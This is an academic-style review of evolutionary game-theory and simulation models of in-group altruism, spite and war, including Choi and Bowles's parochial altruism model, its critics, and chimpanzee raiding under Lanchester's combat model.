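In the basic lottery contest, visible altruism towards a team-mate can lower the altruist's own payoff. Suppose two groups of two compete for a prize worth 100 to each winner, and each group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts. If all four players are self-interested, they can split their groups' spending evenly, at 12.5 each, and each then expects 37.5. Now let one player visibly give her team-mate's payoff a weight of 0.1. She wants the group to spend slightly more than her team-mate wants it to, so the team-mate can stop contributing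 and leave her to do all the spending. Her group wins 52% of the time, but she spends 27.4 and expects only 24.9, while her team-mate expects 52.4. If she had instead been slightly spiteful towards her team-mate, the team-mate would have done all the spending and she would have expected 50.

In Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, the outcome depends on how well one member's effort can replace another's. The contest is between m groups of two, drawn at random from an infinitely large population. Each winner receives the same prize, each unit of effort costs the same as the last, and everyone can see everyone's preferences. A group's strength is

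(x₁^r + x₂^r)^(1/r),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two members' efforts. At r = 1 the efforts simply add up. As r falls, each member's effort becomes more useful when the other also works hard, and when r is very negative the group is almost as weak as its less active member.

Cheikbossian considers only the weight a on the team-mate's payoff, which may be positive or negative. There is no separate weight for rivals, on the ground that more effort for the team already harms them. The stable weight is

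a = [(m² − 2)(1 − r) − m] / [(m² + 2)(1 − r) − m(1 − 2r)].

With two groups, this simplifies to a = −r/(2 − r), so team-mates are altruistic towards each other when r is negative and spiteful when it is positive. The table gives the stable weights for one negative and one positive value of r.

| Number of competing groups | Efforts are fairly easy to replace (r = 0.5) | Efforts depend strongly on each other (r = −1) |
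|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.07 |

These weights are far larger than Konrad and Morath's. Equilibrium effort is 1 + a times what self-interested players would spend, so with two groups it is a third below that level in the left-hand column and a third above it in the right-hand one. In groups of two, a weight of 1 produces the coordinated level of effort, and the last two entries on the right produce slightly more. A member with either of those last two weights cares more about her team-mate's payoff than her own, which Cheikbossian considers possible for couples or parents.

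Whether selection favours altruism or spite depends on how others react to an altruist. Her team-mate is tempted to do less, but if their efforts depend on each other, her extra work also makes the team-mate's effort more productive. With two evenly matched groups, a slight increase in one player's altruism leaves the rivals' effort unchanged, so only the team-mate's reaction matters. With three or more groups, the rivals cut back when they see a more determined opponent, which can make altruism stable even if the team-mate works less in response. When one team-mate's effort can too easily replace the other's, no stable weight exists and selection favours ever more spite between them. With two groups, this happens once r exceeds about 0.76, which includes the ordinary case where efforts add up.

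So the two theories give different results for the same contest, in which two groups compete and efforts add up. Konrad and Morath find a little altruism within the group or spite towards rivals, while Cheikbossian finds runaway spite within the team. The theories assume different population sizes and differ on whether players can see each other's preferences. In an infinitely large population, one player cannot affect the average payoff, so the mechanism behind Konrad and Morath's result disappears. Reviewing earlier work, Cheikbossian notes that self-interest is generally stable if preferences are also invisible.

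| Model | Are preferences visible? | Population | Effort | Stable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konrad and Morath | No | The 2n contestants | One kind, at linear cost, adding up within the group | Slight altruism, slight spite towards rivals, or a mixture |
| Eaton and colleagues | Yes | Very large, meeting in two groups of two | One kind to seize a resource, another to process it | Altruism towards the team-mate and spite towards rivals, in simulations |
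| Cheikbossian | Yes | Infinite, meeting in m groups of two | One kind, at linear cost, more or less replaceable | Altruism or spite towards the team-mate, sometimes strong |

The more realistic assumption about visibility depends on the setting. People who have hunted or worked together for years probably know who is reliable, while strangers who meet once behind computer screens in a laboratory have no way to tell. People probably also know less about their rivals than about their team-mates, and neither model includes that difference. Full visibility may not be necessary. Cheikbossian cites 2007 work by Aviad Heifetz and colleagues in which preferences that depart from self-interest can succeed even when others see them imperfectly. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that even when preferences are invisible, selection favours some degree of moral concern over pure self-interest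 if people meet others of their own type more often than chance would imply.

The public-goods paper establishes stability only against mutants whose preferences differ slightly from everyone else's, so mutants with very different preferences might still be able to invade. Altruism that spreads in this way does not make people better off. With two groups, r = −1 and a prize worth 100, every player ends up with 33.3, compared with 37.5 if all four had been self-interested, because both groups spend more while their chances of winning stay even.

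All of these contests except that of Eaton and colleagues have a prize of fixed value. In *The evolutionary stability of in-group altruism in productive and destructive group contests* (Cheikbossian, 2021), the groups' efforts reduce the prize's value in destructive contests, such as wars, and increase it in productive ones, such as patent races. Players in this model can attach weights to the payoffs of both team-mates and rivals. The stable degree of altruism towards team-mates is always higher in destructive contests than in productive ones. Strongly productive contests lead to spite between team-mates, although smaller groups and a larger number of competitors make this less likely.

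The ranking holds even though destruction gives everybody a reason to hold back, because it concerns how much people value their team-mates' payoffs rather than how much they spend. In a war, an altruist must also consider the damage that her own effort does to the prize her team-mates hope to enjoy, so caring more about them need not make her fight proportionally harder.

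## The parochial altruism and war model

In Konrad and Morath's model, a group that loses a contest goes without the prize but survives. After a war, the losing group may disappear and the winners' children may take over its land, so selection can be much stronger than in a contest where the best-placed mutant gains only a slight lead over the average. Charles Darwin thought war might foster solidarity within groups. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) presents probably the best-known model of how this could have happened among early humans.

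Choi and Bowles's explanation relies on multilevel selection, in which selection acts both on individuals within groups and on groups competing with one another. A trait can become rarer inside every group and still spread through the population if groups where it is common replace groups where it is rare. Some earlier models of this kind assumed that groups fight. In Choi and Bowles's model, the frequency of war depends on the traits of group members, so hostility, altruism and war can rise or fall together.

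### Four types of people

Everyone in the model inherits two traits. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves, and non-altruists do not. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, while tolerant people deal with them peacefully. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) describes the traits as independent preferences, so a person can have either one without the other.

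Only parochial altruists, who are both altruistic toward their group and hostile to outsiders, fight. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices for their group but are not hostile to outsiders. Parochial non-altruists are hostile but will not risk their lives, so they help provoke wars that others fight.

Inside a group, each altruist gives up c = 0.01 to produce a public good worth b = 0.02, which all 26 members share equally, so she gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member also receives g = 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group. This benefit stands for trade, help in hard times and the use of land that hostile groups would leave empty between them. If everyone in the other group is tolerant, the benefit totals 0.026, more than the 0.02 each member gets from the public good when everyone in the group is an altruist.

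The table shows what a member of each type receives if half of her group are altruists and the group peacefully meets a neighbouring group in which 80% are tolerant.

| Type | Pays for the public good | Gains from peaceful contact | Fights | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No | 0.031 |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No | 0.021 |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No | 0.010 |
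| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes | 0.000 |

People with higher payoffs have more children, so selection inside the group works against both traits. Altruists do worse whatever the other members do. Parochial people do worse whenever the meeting is peaceful, and no better when it is hostile, because then nobody gains from contact. (The published payoffs can be negative, so the simulation must add some basic amount that everyone receives. If that amount is 1, contributing to the public good costs an altruist about 1% of her offspring.)

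Choi and Bowles also fix the size of every group, so a group that cooperates well or trades a lot has no more children than any other, and only conquest lets one group leave more descendants than another. They leave out another way altruism could spread, in which altruistic groups send out more emigrants. These choices make altruism harder to evolve and isolate the effect of war, but as a result the model cannot show whether altruism needed war to spread.

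### What happens in a generation

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 people. A group of 26 represents one generation of a community of about 78, which might be an alliance of three foraging bands. According to Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist, so the first altruists and the first parochial people appear by mutation. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

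1. Each group meets another. If T₁ and T₂ are the tolerant shares of the two groups, the meeting is hostile with probability 1 − T₁T₂. This is the chance that at least one of two people, one picked at random from each group, is parochial.
2. Hostility leads to war with probability D, the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. The group with the larger share wins with probability ½ + ½D. Otherwise the war is a draw, so the weaker side can never win.
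3. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If one side loses, each of its remaining members, fighter or not, then dies with probability 2.5D. When D is 0.4 or more, nobody on the losing side survives.
4. Children of randomly paired survivors from the winning group take the places of the dead in both groups.
5. The members of each group produce and share the public good. They then have children in proportion to their share of the group's total payoff.
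6. The parents die, and 25% of the new generation moves to other groups at random.

The simulation repeats these steps 50,000 times. Choi and Bowles took the migration rate from the movements of known hunter-gatherers. They made war more likely between unequal groups because evenly matched groups of humans and other primates tend to avoid damaging fights.

Inheritance does not favour parochial altruists. A child inherits each trait separately, at random, from one parent or the other, so if a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist have a child together, it is equally likely to be any of the four types. A mutation rate of 0.5% adds more randomness. Choi and Bowles also tried a version in which the winners kill fewer of the losers and the surviving fighters have children with those who remain. This version favoured parochial altruists more strongly, because every replacement had a fighter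 as a parent.

### One encounter

Suppose that group 1 has 20% tolerant members and 60% parochial altruists, while group 2 has 50% tolerant members and 30% parochial altruists. The remaining 20% of each group are parochial non-altruists. The chance of hostility is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The difference in the share of fighters, who are the parochial altruists, is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, so hostility leads to war 30% of the time. If there is a war, group 1 wins with probability 0.65.

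| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful meeting | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Hostility without war | 0.90 × 0.70 | 63% |
| War that ends in a draw | 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.35 | 9.5% |
| War that group 1 wins | 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.65 | 17.5% |

If group 1 wins, it loses an average of 14% of its 15.6 fighters, or about 2.2 people. Group 2 loses the same share of its 7.8 fighters, or about 1.1 people. Because group 2 lost, 75% (2.5 × 0.30) of its survivors then die. That is another 18.7 people, which leaves only about 6 of its 26 members.

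The next table shows how the share of parochial altruists changes. The calculation assumes that all tolerant members of group 1 are non-altruists, the least favourable case for the spread of fighters.

| | Before the war | Among the survivors | After the winners' children fill the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 27% | 45% |
| Both groups together | 45% | 50% | 50% |

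The war lowers the fighters' share of each group, because fighters are more likely to die than their group-mates. But their share of the two groups combined rises from 45% to 50%, because most of the dead belonged to the group with fewer fighters. This is an example of multilevel selection, in which selection between the groups favours the fighters more strongly than selection within each group disfavours them.

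A draw kills only fighters, so their share falls from 45% before the war to 41% among the survivors. Group 1 wins 65% of the wars between these groups and draws the rest, so the fighters' average share after a war is about 47%, still higher than before.

### Why fighters are altruists

Victory makes every member of a group, including its fighters, more likely to survive, and lets the survivors have extra children to replace the dead. Choi and Bowles found that a fighter's added risk of death far outweighs her share of these gains. For most mixtures of types in the population, someone who became a parochial altruist would lose more than what she gives up by contributing to the public good.

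Suppose that one parochial non-altruist in group 1 of the encounter above becomes a fighter. The difference between the groups grows from 0.30 to 0.34. Her group's chance of conquering its neighbour rises from 17.5% to 20.4%, and a conquest would kill more of the losers and leave more places to fill. But her own chance of dying in the war rises from zero to 4.3%. If each survivor leaves one descendant on average, plus an equal share of those who fill the empty places, her expected number of descendants falls by about 2%, even before counting what she contributes to the public good. Her decision raises the expected number for each of her group-mates by 3 to 4%.

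Choi and Bowles therefore call fighters altruists in the standard biological sense, meaning that they lower their own reproductive success while raising that of others in their group. Free-riding is a problem here too, because each member would do best if the others fought and she stayed home.

### Why uneven wars favour fighters

Biologists often explain sacrifices of this kind by kinship, since a gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives who carry the same gene. Choi and Bowles argue that kinship does not explain their result, because the groups in their model are fairly large, a quarter of each generation moves away at random, couples within a group form at random, and people do not seek out others of their own type.

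The explanation depends on which groups fight each other. Groups with equal shares of parochial altruists, the model's fighters, never go to war, and wars are most likely when one side has many more fighters than the other. Most fighters in a war are therefore on the stronger side. In the worked example, group 1 contains two-thirds of the fighters but only 36% of everyone else. When it wins, most of the benefits go to fighters and most of the deaths are among non-fighters, even though nobody in the model chooses whom to help.

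The result changes if the groups have nearly equal shares of parochial altruists. Suppose parochial altruists make up 60% of group 1 and 55% of group 2. If the groups fight and group 1 wins, the share of parochial altruists among the survivors falls from 57.5% to 54%, because both sides lose many fighters and defeat kills only 12.5% of the losing group's remaining members. But hostility between these groups leads to war only 5% of the time.

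The gains from peaceful contact go mainly to tolerant people whose neighbours are also tolerant, because two groups that are each 90% tolerant meet peacefully 81% of the time, while two groups that are each 10% tolerant do so only 1% of the time.

### A peaceful regime and a warlike one

Choi and Bowles started simulations from 100 different mixtures of the two traits and recorded how the population changed over five million generations in total. Over long periods, the population spent most of its time in one of two conditions, with altruists and parochial people each making up about 15% of the population in one and about 85% in the other.

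| | Peaceful regime | Warlike regime |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altruists | About 15% | About 85% |
| Share of parochial people | About 15% | About 85% |
| Share with both traits | 4% | Two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings | 24% | Three-quarters |

The last figure for the warlike regime should be read with some caution. If two-thirds of the population are parochial altruists, at most a third can be tolerant. The formula for hostility then implies that about nine in ten meetings should be hostile.

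Each regime sustains itself. When most people are tolerant non-altruists, wars are rare and peaceful contact is valuable, so altruism and hostility do not spread, because both put people at a disadvantage within their own group. When parochial altruists are common, frequent hostility removes the gains from tolerance, and a group with few fighters risks losing most of its members to a neighbour with many. Neither trait could have spread this way without the other, because tolerant altruists do not fight for their group and hostile non-altruists start conflicts without helping to win them.

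Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70% of the population. Above that range there are more potential fighters but fewer wars, because groups are usually too evenly matched. In the middle range, groups differ more in their share of parochial altruists, as a rough calculation shows. If chance alone decided who belonged to a group of 26, its share would typically differ from the population average by about 10 percentage points when that average was 50%, but by only 4 points when it was 4%.

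In the warlike regime, war kills 3.6% of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles compare this with a figure more than three times as high, which Bowles had estimated a year earlier from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. If that estimate is roughly right, the model does not require an implausible amount of killing. Nor does it require very frequent wars. War in 10 to 20% of encounters is enough to keep parochial altruism common, according to *The Sharp End of Altruism* (Arrow, 2007), a commentary on the model quoted in *Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Bownds, 2007).

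The population rarely switches between regimes, but when it does, it switches quickly. A switch from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Switches in either direction can happen without an outside event, because mutation, migration, the pairing of parents and groups, and the results of particular wars are all partly random. Together they sometimes push the population far enough for selection to complete the switch.

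Choi and Bowles suggest that these rapid changes could help explain why some human populations expanded so fast, including the spread from Africa to Australia in no more than 10,000 years. This claim is more speculative than their main result. In their simulation, groups with many fighters can replace their neighbours quickly, but the model has no map and does not represent any actual migration.

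### Group size, migration and mortality

War favours parochial altruists only if groups differ in how many they contain. Larger groups and more migration reduce these differences, and so lower the number of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths.

Group size matters largely because small groups differ more by chance. If people joined groups at random, making groups four times as large would halve the typical difference between them, and the chance that hostility led to war would fall in proportion. Migration also makes groups more alike, because the newcomers to every group come from the same pool. At the benchmark rate of 25%, a difference of 0.30 between two groups shrinks to about 0.23 in one generation, which reduces both the chance of war and the deaths that follow a defeat. In *Leaders of war*, a later model in which a single leader decides for each group, small groups and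 low migration also increase competition between groups.

The two kinds of mortality have different effects:

- **Deaths among the losers:** When defeat kills more people, both parochial altruists and war deaths become more common. The winning group then fills more places with its own children, which strengthens selection between groups.
- **Deaths among fighters:** Raising the risk for fighters at first increases the share of people who die in war. Beyond a certain point that share falls, because so few parochial altruists survive that wars become rare.

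Plausible changes to the cost and benefit of the public good make little difference. This fits the model, because every group member gets the same benefit and group size is fixed, so the good's value barely affects who has more children. The cost of contributing is also small compared with a fighter's 14% chance of dying in a war.

The simulations suggest that war can sustain altruism when groups are small, when they remain different despite migration, and when defeat is deadly enough for the winners to replace much of the losing group. If soldiers died but the losing population stayed in place, fighters would gain no comparable advantage.

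### From hypothetical genes to human behaviour

Choi and Bowles connect the model to an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which participants gave more to members of their own language group. Participants also punished people who had been ungenerous towards members of that group, and punished outsiders more severely than insiders. The punishment cost its target three times what it cost the punisher, so punishing an outsider left the punisher's group better off relative to the outsider's group.

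The model could explain this pattern. Tolerant altruists should be willing to help insiders and outsiders, and to punish norm-breakers whichever group the victim belongs to. Parochial altruists should favour their own group when giving and punish more severely when the victim is one of their own. But the experiment came before the model, and people can also learn to favour their own group, so the results do not show that war produced the behaviour. Böhm and colleagues test the model's assumptions about the two preferences on living people.

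The model can be read in two ways, according to the preprint of Choi and Bowles's paper. In the biological reading, the four types represent the genetic makeup of populations that evolved over very long periods. Choi and Bowles chose group sizes, migration rates and war deaths to match what they believed about human life before about 7,000 years ago.

Choi and Bowles state that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, or that such genes, if they existed, could produce behaviour as complex as helping others or taking part in deadly conflict. Their simulations show only that an inherited tendency towards war, if people had one, could have evolved together with altruism.

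Choi and Bowles also warn against applying the model directly to people today. Children in the simulation inherit their behaviour from their parents alone, but real people also learn from friends and other adults. Teaching and chance experience can redirect a person's hostility towards outsiders or overcome it.

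## Objections to the war model and rival explanations

Choi and Bowles showed that war could have made parochial altruists common if early human life resembled their simulation. Critics doubt that it did. They question how often people died in wars, how much neighbouring groups differed, and whether victors replaced the groups they defeated.

### How deadly ancestral wars were

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) gathered the available evidence on war deaths among hunter-gatherers. The 34 sources he examined gave usable figures for 15 archaeological sites or groups of sites and eight peoples described by ethnographers. War accounted for an average of 14% of adult deaths in each set. He defined war broadly as any event in which a coalition from one group tries to injure members of another, which includes ambushes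 and revenge killings as well as battles.

The rates behind the average vary widely. At one burial site in Nubia, 12,000 to 14,000 years old, war caused 46% of deaths. At another site nearby from the same period, the figure was 3%, and at Gobero in Niger it was zero. Nine of the 15 archaeological entries are less than 7,000 years old, later than the period Choi and Bowles had in mind. The six older ones average 16%, but only 10% without the first Nubian site.

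Bowles lists biases that could make skeletal evidence overstate or understate deaths in war. Many foragers did not bury their dead, archaeologists may be more eager to publish signs of violence than their absence, and a skeleton rarely shows whether the killer came from another group. On the other hand, most skeletons are incomplete, and many wounds leave no mark on them. When American army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

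The ethnographic evidence is also open to dispute. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined killings in 21 mobile forager societies. More than half of the killings had a single perpetrator, and almost two-thirds were accidents, executions within the group, or the result of family disputes and personal quarrels. Such deaths don't help one group replace another. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann cite this study in *Parochial Altruism* (2016) when they call the evidence for the war model's assumptions "mixed". Glowacki writes in *Myths About the Evolution of War* that researchers still disagree about whether war is recent or old enough to have shaped human evolution.

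Bowles argues indirectly that war was frequent. Forager populations living in peace can grow by more than 2% a year, yet the human population barely grew in the 100,000 years before about 20,000 years ago. Frequent killing would help explain the slow growth, but so would hunger or disease.

### From killings to conquest

To estimate how much selection these deaths could have caused, Bowles treated them as if they came from all-or-nothing wars, in which everyone on the losing side dies and the winners take the whole territory. Each side wins half of these wars on average. If war causes a share d of all deaths, a group must therefore fight such a war with probability 2d in each generation. An altruistic trait can spread if it reduces its bearer's reproductive success by less than

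c* = 4dλ · [F/(1 − F) + 1/n].

Here n is the size of a group, and F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them. The number λ measures how much altruists help their group to win. Bowles uses λ = 2, so a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60% of the time.

He applied the formula to three peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where F is 0.040.

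| People | Share of deaths caused by war | Highest cost at which altruism spreads, groups of 26 | The same, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

A 3% fitness disadvantage is substantial. Without competition between groups, it would reduce the share of altruists from 90% to 10% in about 150 generations.

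But frequent war also makes fighting more costly. In Bowles's own example, a warrior has a 20% chance of dying in a war that the group wins, while other members run no risk. Everyone dies in a lost war. Being a warrior therefore costs 0.2d, and because c* is also proportional to d, the death rate cancels out. Warriors spread if

4λ · [F/(1 − F) + 1/n] > 0.2,

however common war was. A lower death rate would slow their spread but not reverse it. The dispute over skeletons matters more for traits that are also costly in peacetime. If such a trait costs 3%, λ is 2 and F has the median value Bowles found among hunter-gatherers (0.075), war must cause about 5% of deaths in very large groups. Of his 23 populations, 18 reach that level.

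Whether warriors spread then depends heavily on λ, which Bowles says there is no way to estimate for hunter-gatherers. With Arnhem Land's value of F and very large groups, the left side of the condition is 0.33 when λ is 2, but only 0.17 when λ is 1, which is too low for warriors to spread.

A harder problem is that scattered killings may not have led to conquests. Bowles thinks most hostilities between foragers were intermittent, with occasional casualties. If raids kill a few people on each side and both groups stay where they are, the deaths are not evidence that groups with more fighters replaced groups with fewer. Bowles replies that weaker groups also lose territory and that displaced survivors die sooner or raise fewer children, so a count of combat deaths may understate the effect of war. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from the mortality figures how often it happened.

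### Were groups different enough?

Migration may have left ancestral groups too genetically similar for even decisive wars to favour fighters. Bowles's median F of 0.075 comes from 18 estimates, most comparing groups with different languages or ethnic identities. He considers this the right comparison because he thinks war was most common at the boundaries of expanding peoples. If the usual enemies were neighbours who intermarried, the relevant figure would be lower.

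The migration rate in Choi and Bowles's simulation is at least consistent with these estimates. If n people make up a group and a fraction m of each generation moves to another group at random, genetic differences between groups settle at about

F = (1 − m)² / [n − (n − 1)(1 − m)²].

For groups of 26 and 25% migration, this gives 0.047, close to the Arnhem Land figure. At 50% migration, F would be only 0.013.

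Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, argue that biologists have exaggerated how much migration hinders altruism. Most models cover only interactions between pairs, or public goods where each contribution adds the same amount, and in those models even modest migration is a serious obstacle. Their framework allows more complex interactions within groups, and altruism can then spread despite high migration. This weakens the general objection, but it does not show that war had the necessary effect.

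### The fighter's own gain, and kinship

Rusch (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, reviews models of parochial altruism and warns of two ways to misread them. Fighters may gain from fighting, in which case they are not altruists. Assumptions about the form and frequency of conflict may also unintentionally make group members close relatives.

Bowles's warriors illustrate the first problem. The term 1/n in his formula represents the warrior's own share of the benefit from making victory more likely. With λ = 2 and groups of 26, this term alone contributes 0.31 to the left side of the condition, more than the 0.2 required. Warriors would therefore spread even if groups did not differ genetically, because fighting would benefit the individual warrior. They are altruists only in groups of more than 40. Bowles assumes groups large enough to leave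 altruists worse off, but in this example the group size he uses for Arnhem Land is too small. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, one extra fighter makes less difference to the result and usually ends up worse off for fighting.

The second problem concerns Choi and Bowles's claim that kinship does not explain their result. Lehmann and Feldman (2008) dispute this claim in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*. In a similar model, they found that removing relatedness sharply weakened selection for fighting.

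Part of this disagreement is about words. Most children in the simulation stay where they were born, so members of a group come to share ancestors. At an F of 0.047, two random members of a group are slightly more related than second cousins. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a costly act can spread if its benefit to others, multiplied by their relatedness to the actor, exceeds its cost to the actor. Bowles calls his own condition the counterpart of that rule for selection between groups. Researchers can therefore describe the same process as competition between groups or as help to distant kin. Under either description, the explanation depends on whether real groups had enough shared ancestry.

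### Starting wars and winning them

Lehmann and Feldman also replace altruism and parochialism with belligerence and bravery. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack, and bravery makes it more likely to win, whether it is attacking or defending. Both traits have drawbacks for him. After a conquest, men from the winning group may take the losers' mates, and women from the winning group may take their territory.

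Men can evolve to fight even if only one sex gains. If only women gain, fighting can still spread because some of those women are the men's relatives. The model is mathematical rather than a simulation, so it gives an approximate condition for each trait to spread. The next table applies these conditions to a case where each group has a 20% chance of attacking per generation, half of the attacks succeed and the victors take half of the breeding places in a conquered group. Its last two columns give the largest disadvantage to a man at which the trait still spreads, as a fraction of how much his group's chance of attacking or winning would rise if all its men had the trait. For bravery, the disadvantage is measured per battle.

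| Adults of each sex | Migration | Belligerence | Bravery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 25% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Bravery helps in both attack and defence, while belligerence helps only when an attack succeeds. Selection for bravery is therefore at least twice as strong as selection for belligerence, and four times as strong when half of all attacks succeed. This suggests that people should be more willing to fight bravely once a war has begun than to start one. Choi and Bowles's model is less suited to making that prediction, because its parochial altruists both provoke wars and fight them.

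In Lehmann and Feldman's model, the strength of selection for bravery depends on who decides how sons behave. For mathematical convenience, the model lets fathers decide. A father is less closely related to his son than the son is to himself, so he is more willing to risk the son's life. If sons decided, selection for bravery could be half as strong. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* (2017) points out that researchers have paid little attention to such conflicts of interest over going to war. Choi and Bowles's model does not explain why nearly all warriors are men, because it has no sexes that behave differently. *Why war is a man's game* (2018) attributes this pattern to men competing for reproduction mainly with other men, and women with other women. Its model can produce exclusively male warfare even if the sexes do not differ in strength or in what they stand to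 gain.

Selection for belligerence and bravery also depends on whether the winners of a war take land or resources. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, compared wars in which the winners resettle the losers' territory with wars in which they take resources and their own group grows for one generation. Selection for both traits was stronger with resettlement, even though he set the number of extra descendants from a victory to be the same in both cases. Choi and Bowles therefore chose the outcome more favourable to these traits when they let winners' children fill the losers' places. Raids for food or goods could still favour fighters, but less strongly.

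### Explanations that rely less on war

Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh's 2011 model still includes selection between groups. According to Silva and Mace's *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (2015), altruism towards one's own group evolves in this model alongside hostility to outsiders, much as it does in Choi and Bowles's model. On this account, people who help their own group more during a conflict should help outsiders less.

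Charles Efferson and colleagues (2024) find in *Super-additive cooperation* that neither competition between groups nor repeated dealings between the same people reliably produces cooperation alone. Repeated dealings fail because they allow strategies that erode cooperation and that earlier models mostly ruled out. Competition between groups fails because the groups quickly become alike and cooperative groups may end up competing with each other. Together, the two mechanisms can produce people who return favours generously within their group and grudgingly outside it. An experiment in Papua New Guinea showed the same pattern.

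Their model predicts that people who mainly reciprocate will stop helping group-mates who do not help in return, whereas Choi and Bowles's altruists contribute regardless of what others do. It also offers an answer to the objection about similar groups, because competition between groups no longer has to sustain cooperation by itself.

Other theories give war a smaller role or none. The review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) mentions two, in which people became cooperative because they needed help raising children or finding food. These theories can explain help within a group, but they don't by themselves explain why people would risk their lives to attack another group.

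### Genes or culture

All of these models can describe inherited genes, and some can also describe learned behaviour. Böhm and colleagues state that critics of Choi and Bowles's assumptions have convinced most scholars that the genetic reading is implausible. They cite five works for this but no survey of opinion, and two of the four authors, Rusch and Glowacki, take part in the debate themselves.

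Other recent work is more cautious. The 2022 chimpanzee review calls the importance of conflict for human cooperation "debated". Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, say that researchers commonly argue for a general human predisposition to parochial altruism, and that others have long challenged this. Citing their own 2024 paper, they add that differences in method probably explain some of the variation between studies. They hold that competition between groups can stabilise cooperation without any genetic coding, because institutions can evolve in the same way. Doubts about the genetic reading are widespread, but these sources do not show that most scholars reject it.

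In cultural group selection, norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. Bowles thinks his model applies even more strongly to culture, because groups differ more in culture than in genes. Newcomers can adopt local customs, so migration need not erase these differences. Lehmann and Feldman also argue that cultural transmission could allow belligerence and bravery to evolve in groups of any size, though their equations apply only if the behaviour affects how many children people have and nobody prefers to copy one variant over the other.

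In the version that Böhm and colleagues test, preferences change during a lifetime or over a few generations. This version avoids the disputes about ancient skeletons and gene flow, but it loses the support that Choi and Bowles drew from matching their simulation to early human life. The fastest switches from peace to war in that simulation took thousands of years. Fighters in it also do worse than group-mates who stay at home, so people who copied their most successful neighbours would learn not to fight. A theory of rapid change has to explain why people still fight. Group-mates might punish shirkers, for example, or people might copy victorious groups.

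Some evidence suggests that parochial altruism is flexible. Ross and Pisor studied two Colombian communities where Afrocolombian and indigenous Emberá people live, and found that it varied considerably both between and within the communities. Where it occurred, it seemed to follow from beliefs about which group was in greater economic need rather than from group identity. A fixed hostility to outsiders would not produce this pattern, but an inherited disposition that responds to circumstances could.

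The effect of conflict on generosity is less clear. Böhm and colleagues consider it well established that exposure to conflict makes people help their own group more. But when Silva and Mace ran field experiments before, during and after sectarian riots in Northern Ireland, people donated less during the violence to their own group's charities, as well as to neutral charities and the other group's. People under threat may have kept more for themselves, or helped their group in ways that charity donations don't measure.

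## Lethal raiding by chimpanzees and the imbalance of power

Choi and Bowles call fighters altruists partly because a fighter in their simulation has a 14% chance of dying in each war. Chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups, but the attackers seldom get hurt. The anthropologists Joseph Manson and Richard Wrangham explained in 1991 how such killing could benefit the attackers, and Wrangham developed the argument in 1999. According to their imbalance-of-power hypothesis, chimpanzees attack when they greatly outnumber a victim, because they can then kill at little risk to themselves.

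Chimpanzee social life creates many such chances. A community, the group that shares a territory, rarely gathers in one place. Its members spend the day in parties that change in size and membership, so a large party from one community sometimes meets a lone neighbour. Males, who stay in the community where they were born, also patrol the edges of its territory. On patrol they walk silently in single file, sniff the ground and stop to listen, according to Arizona State University's *ASU-led study shows how working together on patrols benefits chimps* (2017).

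Killing a rival weakens his community and may make its land safer to use. If the attack carries almost no risk, a male who joins in may be doing what is best for himself. Raiding would then require no self-sacrifice, and selection between groups would not be needed to explain it. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* avoids the word "altruism" because researchers have no evidence that animals other than humans sacrifice themselves in these conflicts.

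### How numbers change the risk

A simple model of combat, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, shows how quickly the danger falls as the odds improve. Suppose that all fighters are equally dangerous, that each can strike any opponent, and that the fight continues until one side is dead. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of opponents still standing. If A fighters face B, the quantity A² − B² stays constant throughout, so the larger side ends with √(A² − B²) fighters. Each of its members therefore dies with probability

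1 − √(1 − 1/r²),

where r = A/B is the ratio of the larger side to the smaller.

| Odds | Risk of death for each member of the larger side |
|---|---|
| Even | 100% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 to 1 | 13% |
| 3 to 1 | 6% |
| 8 to 1 | 0.8% |

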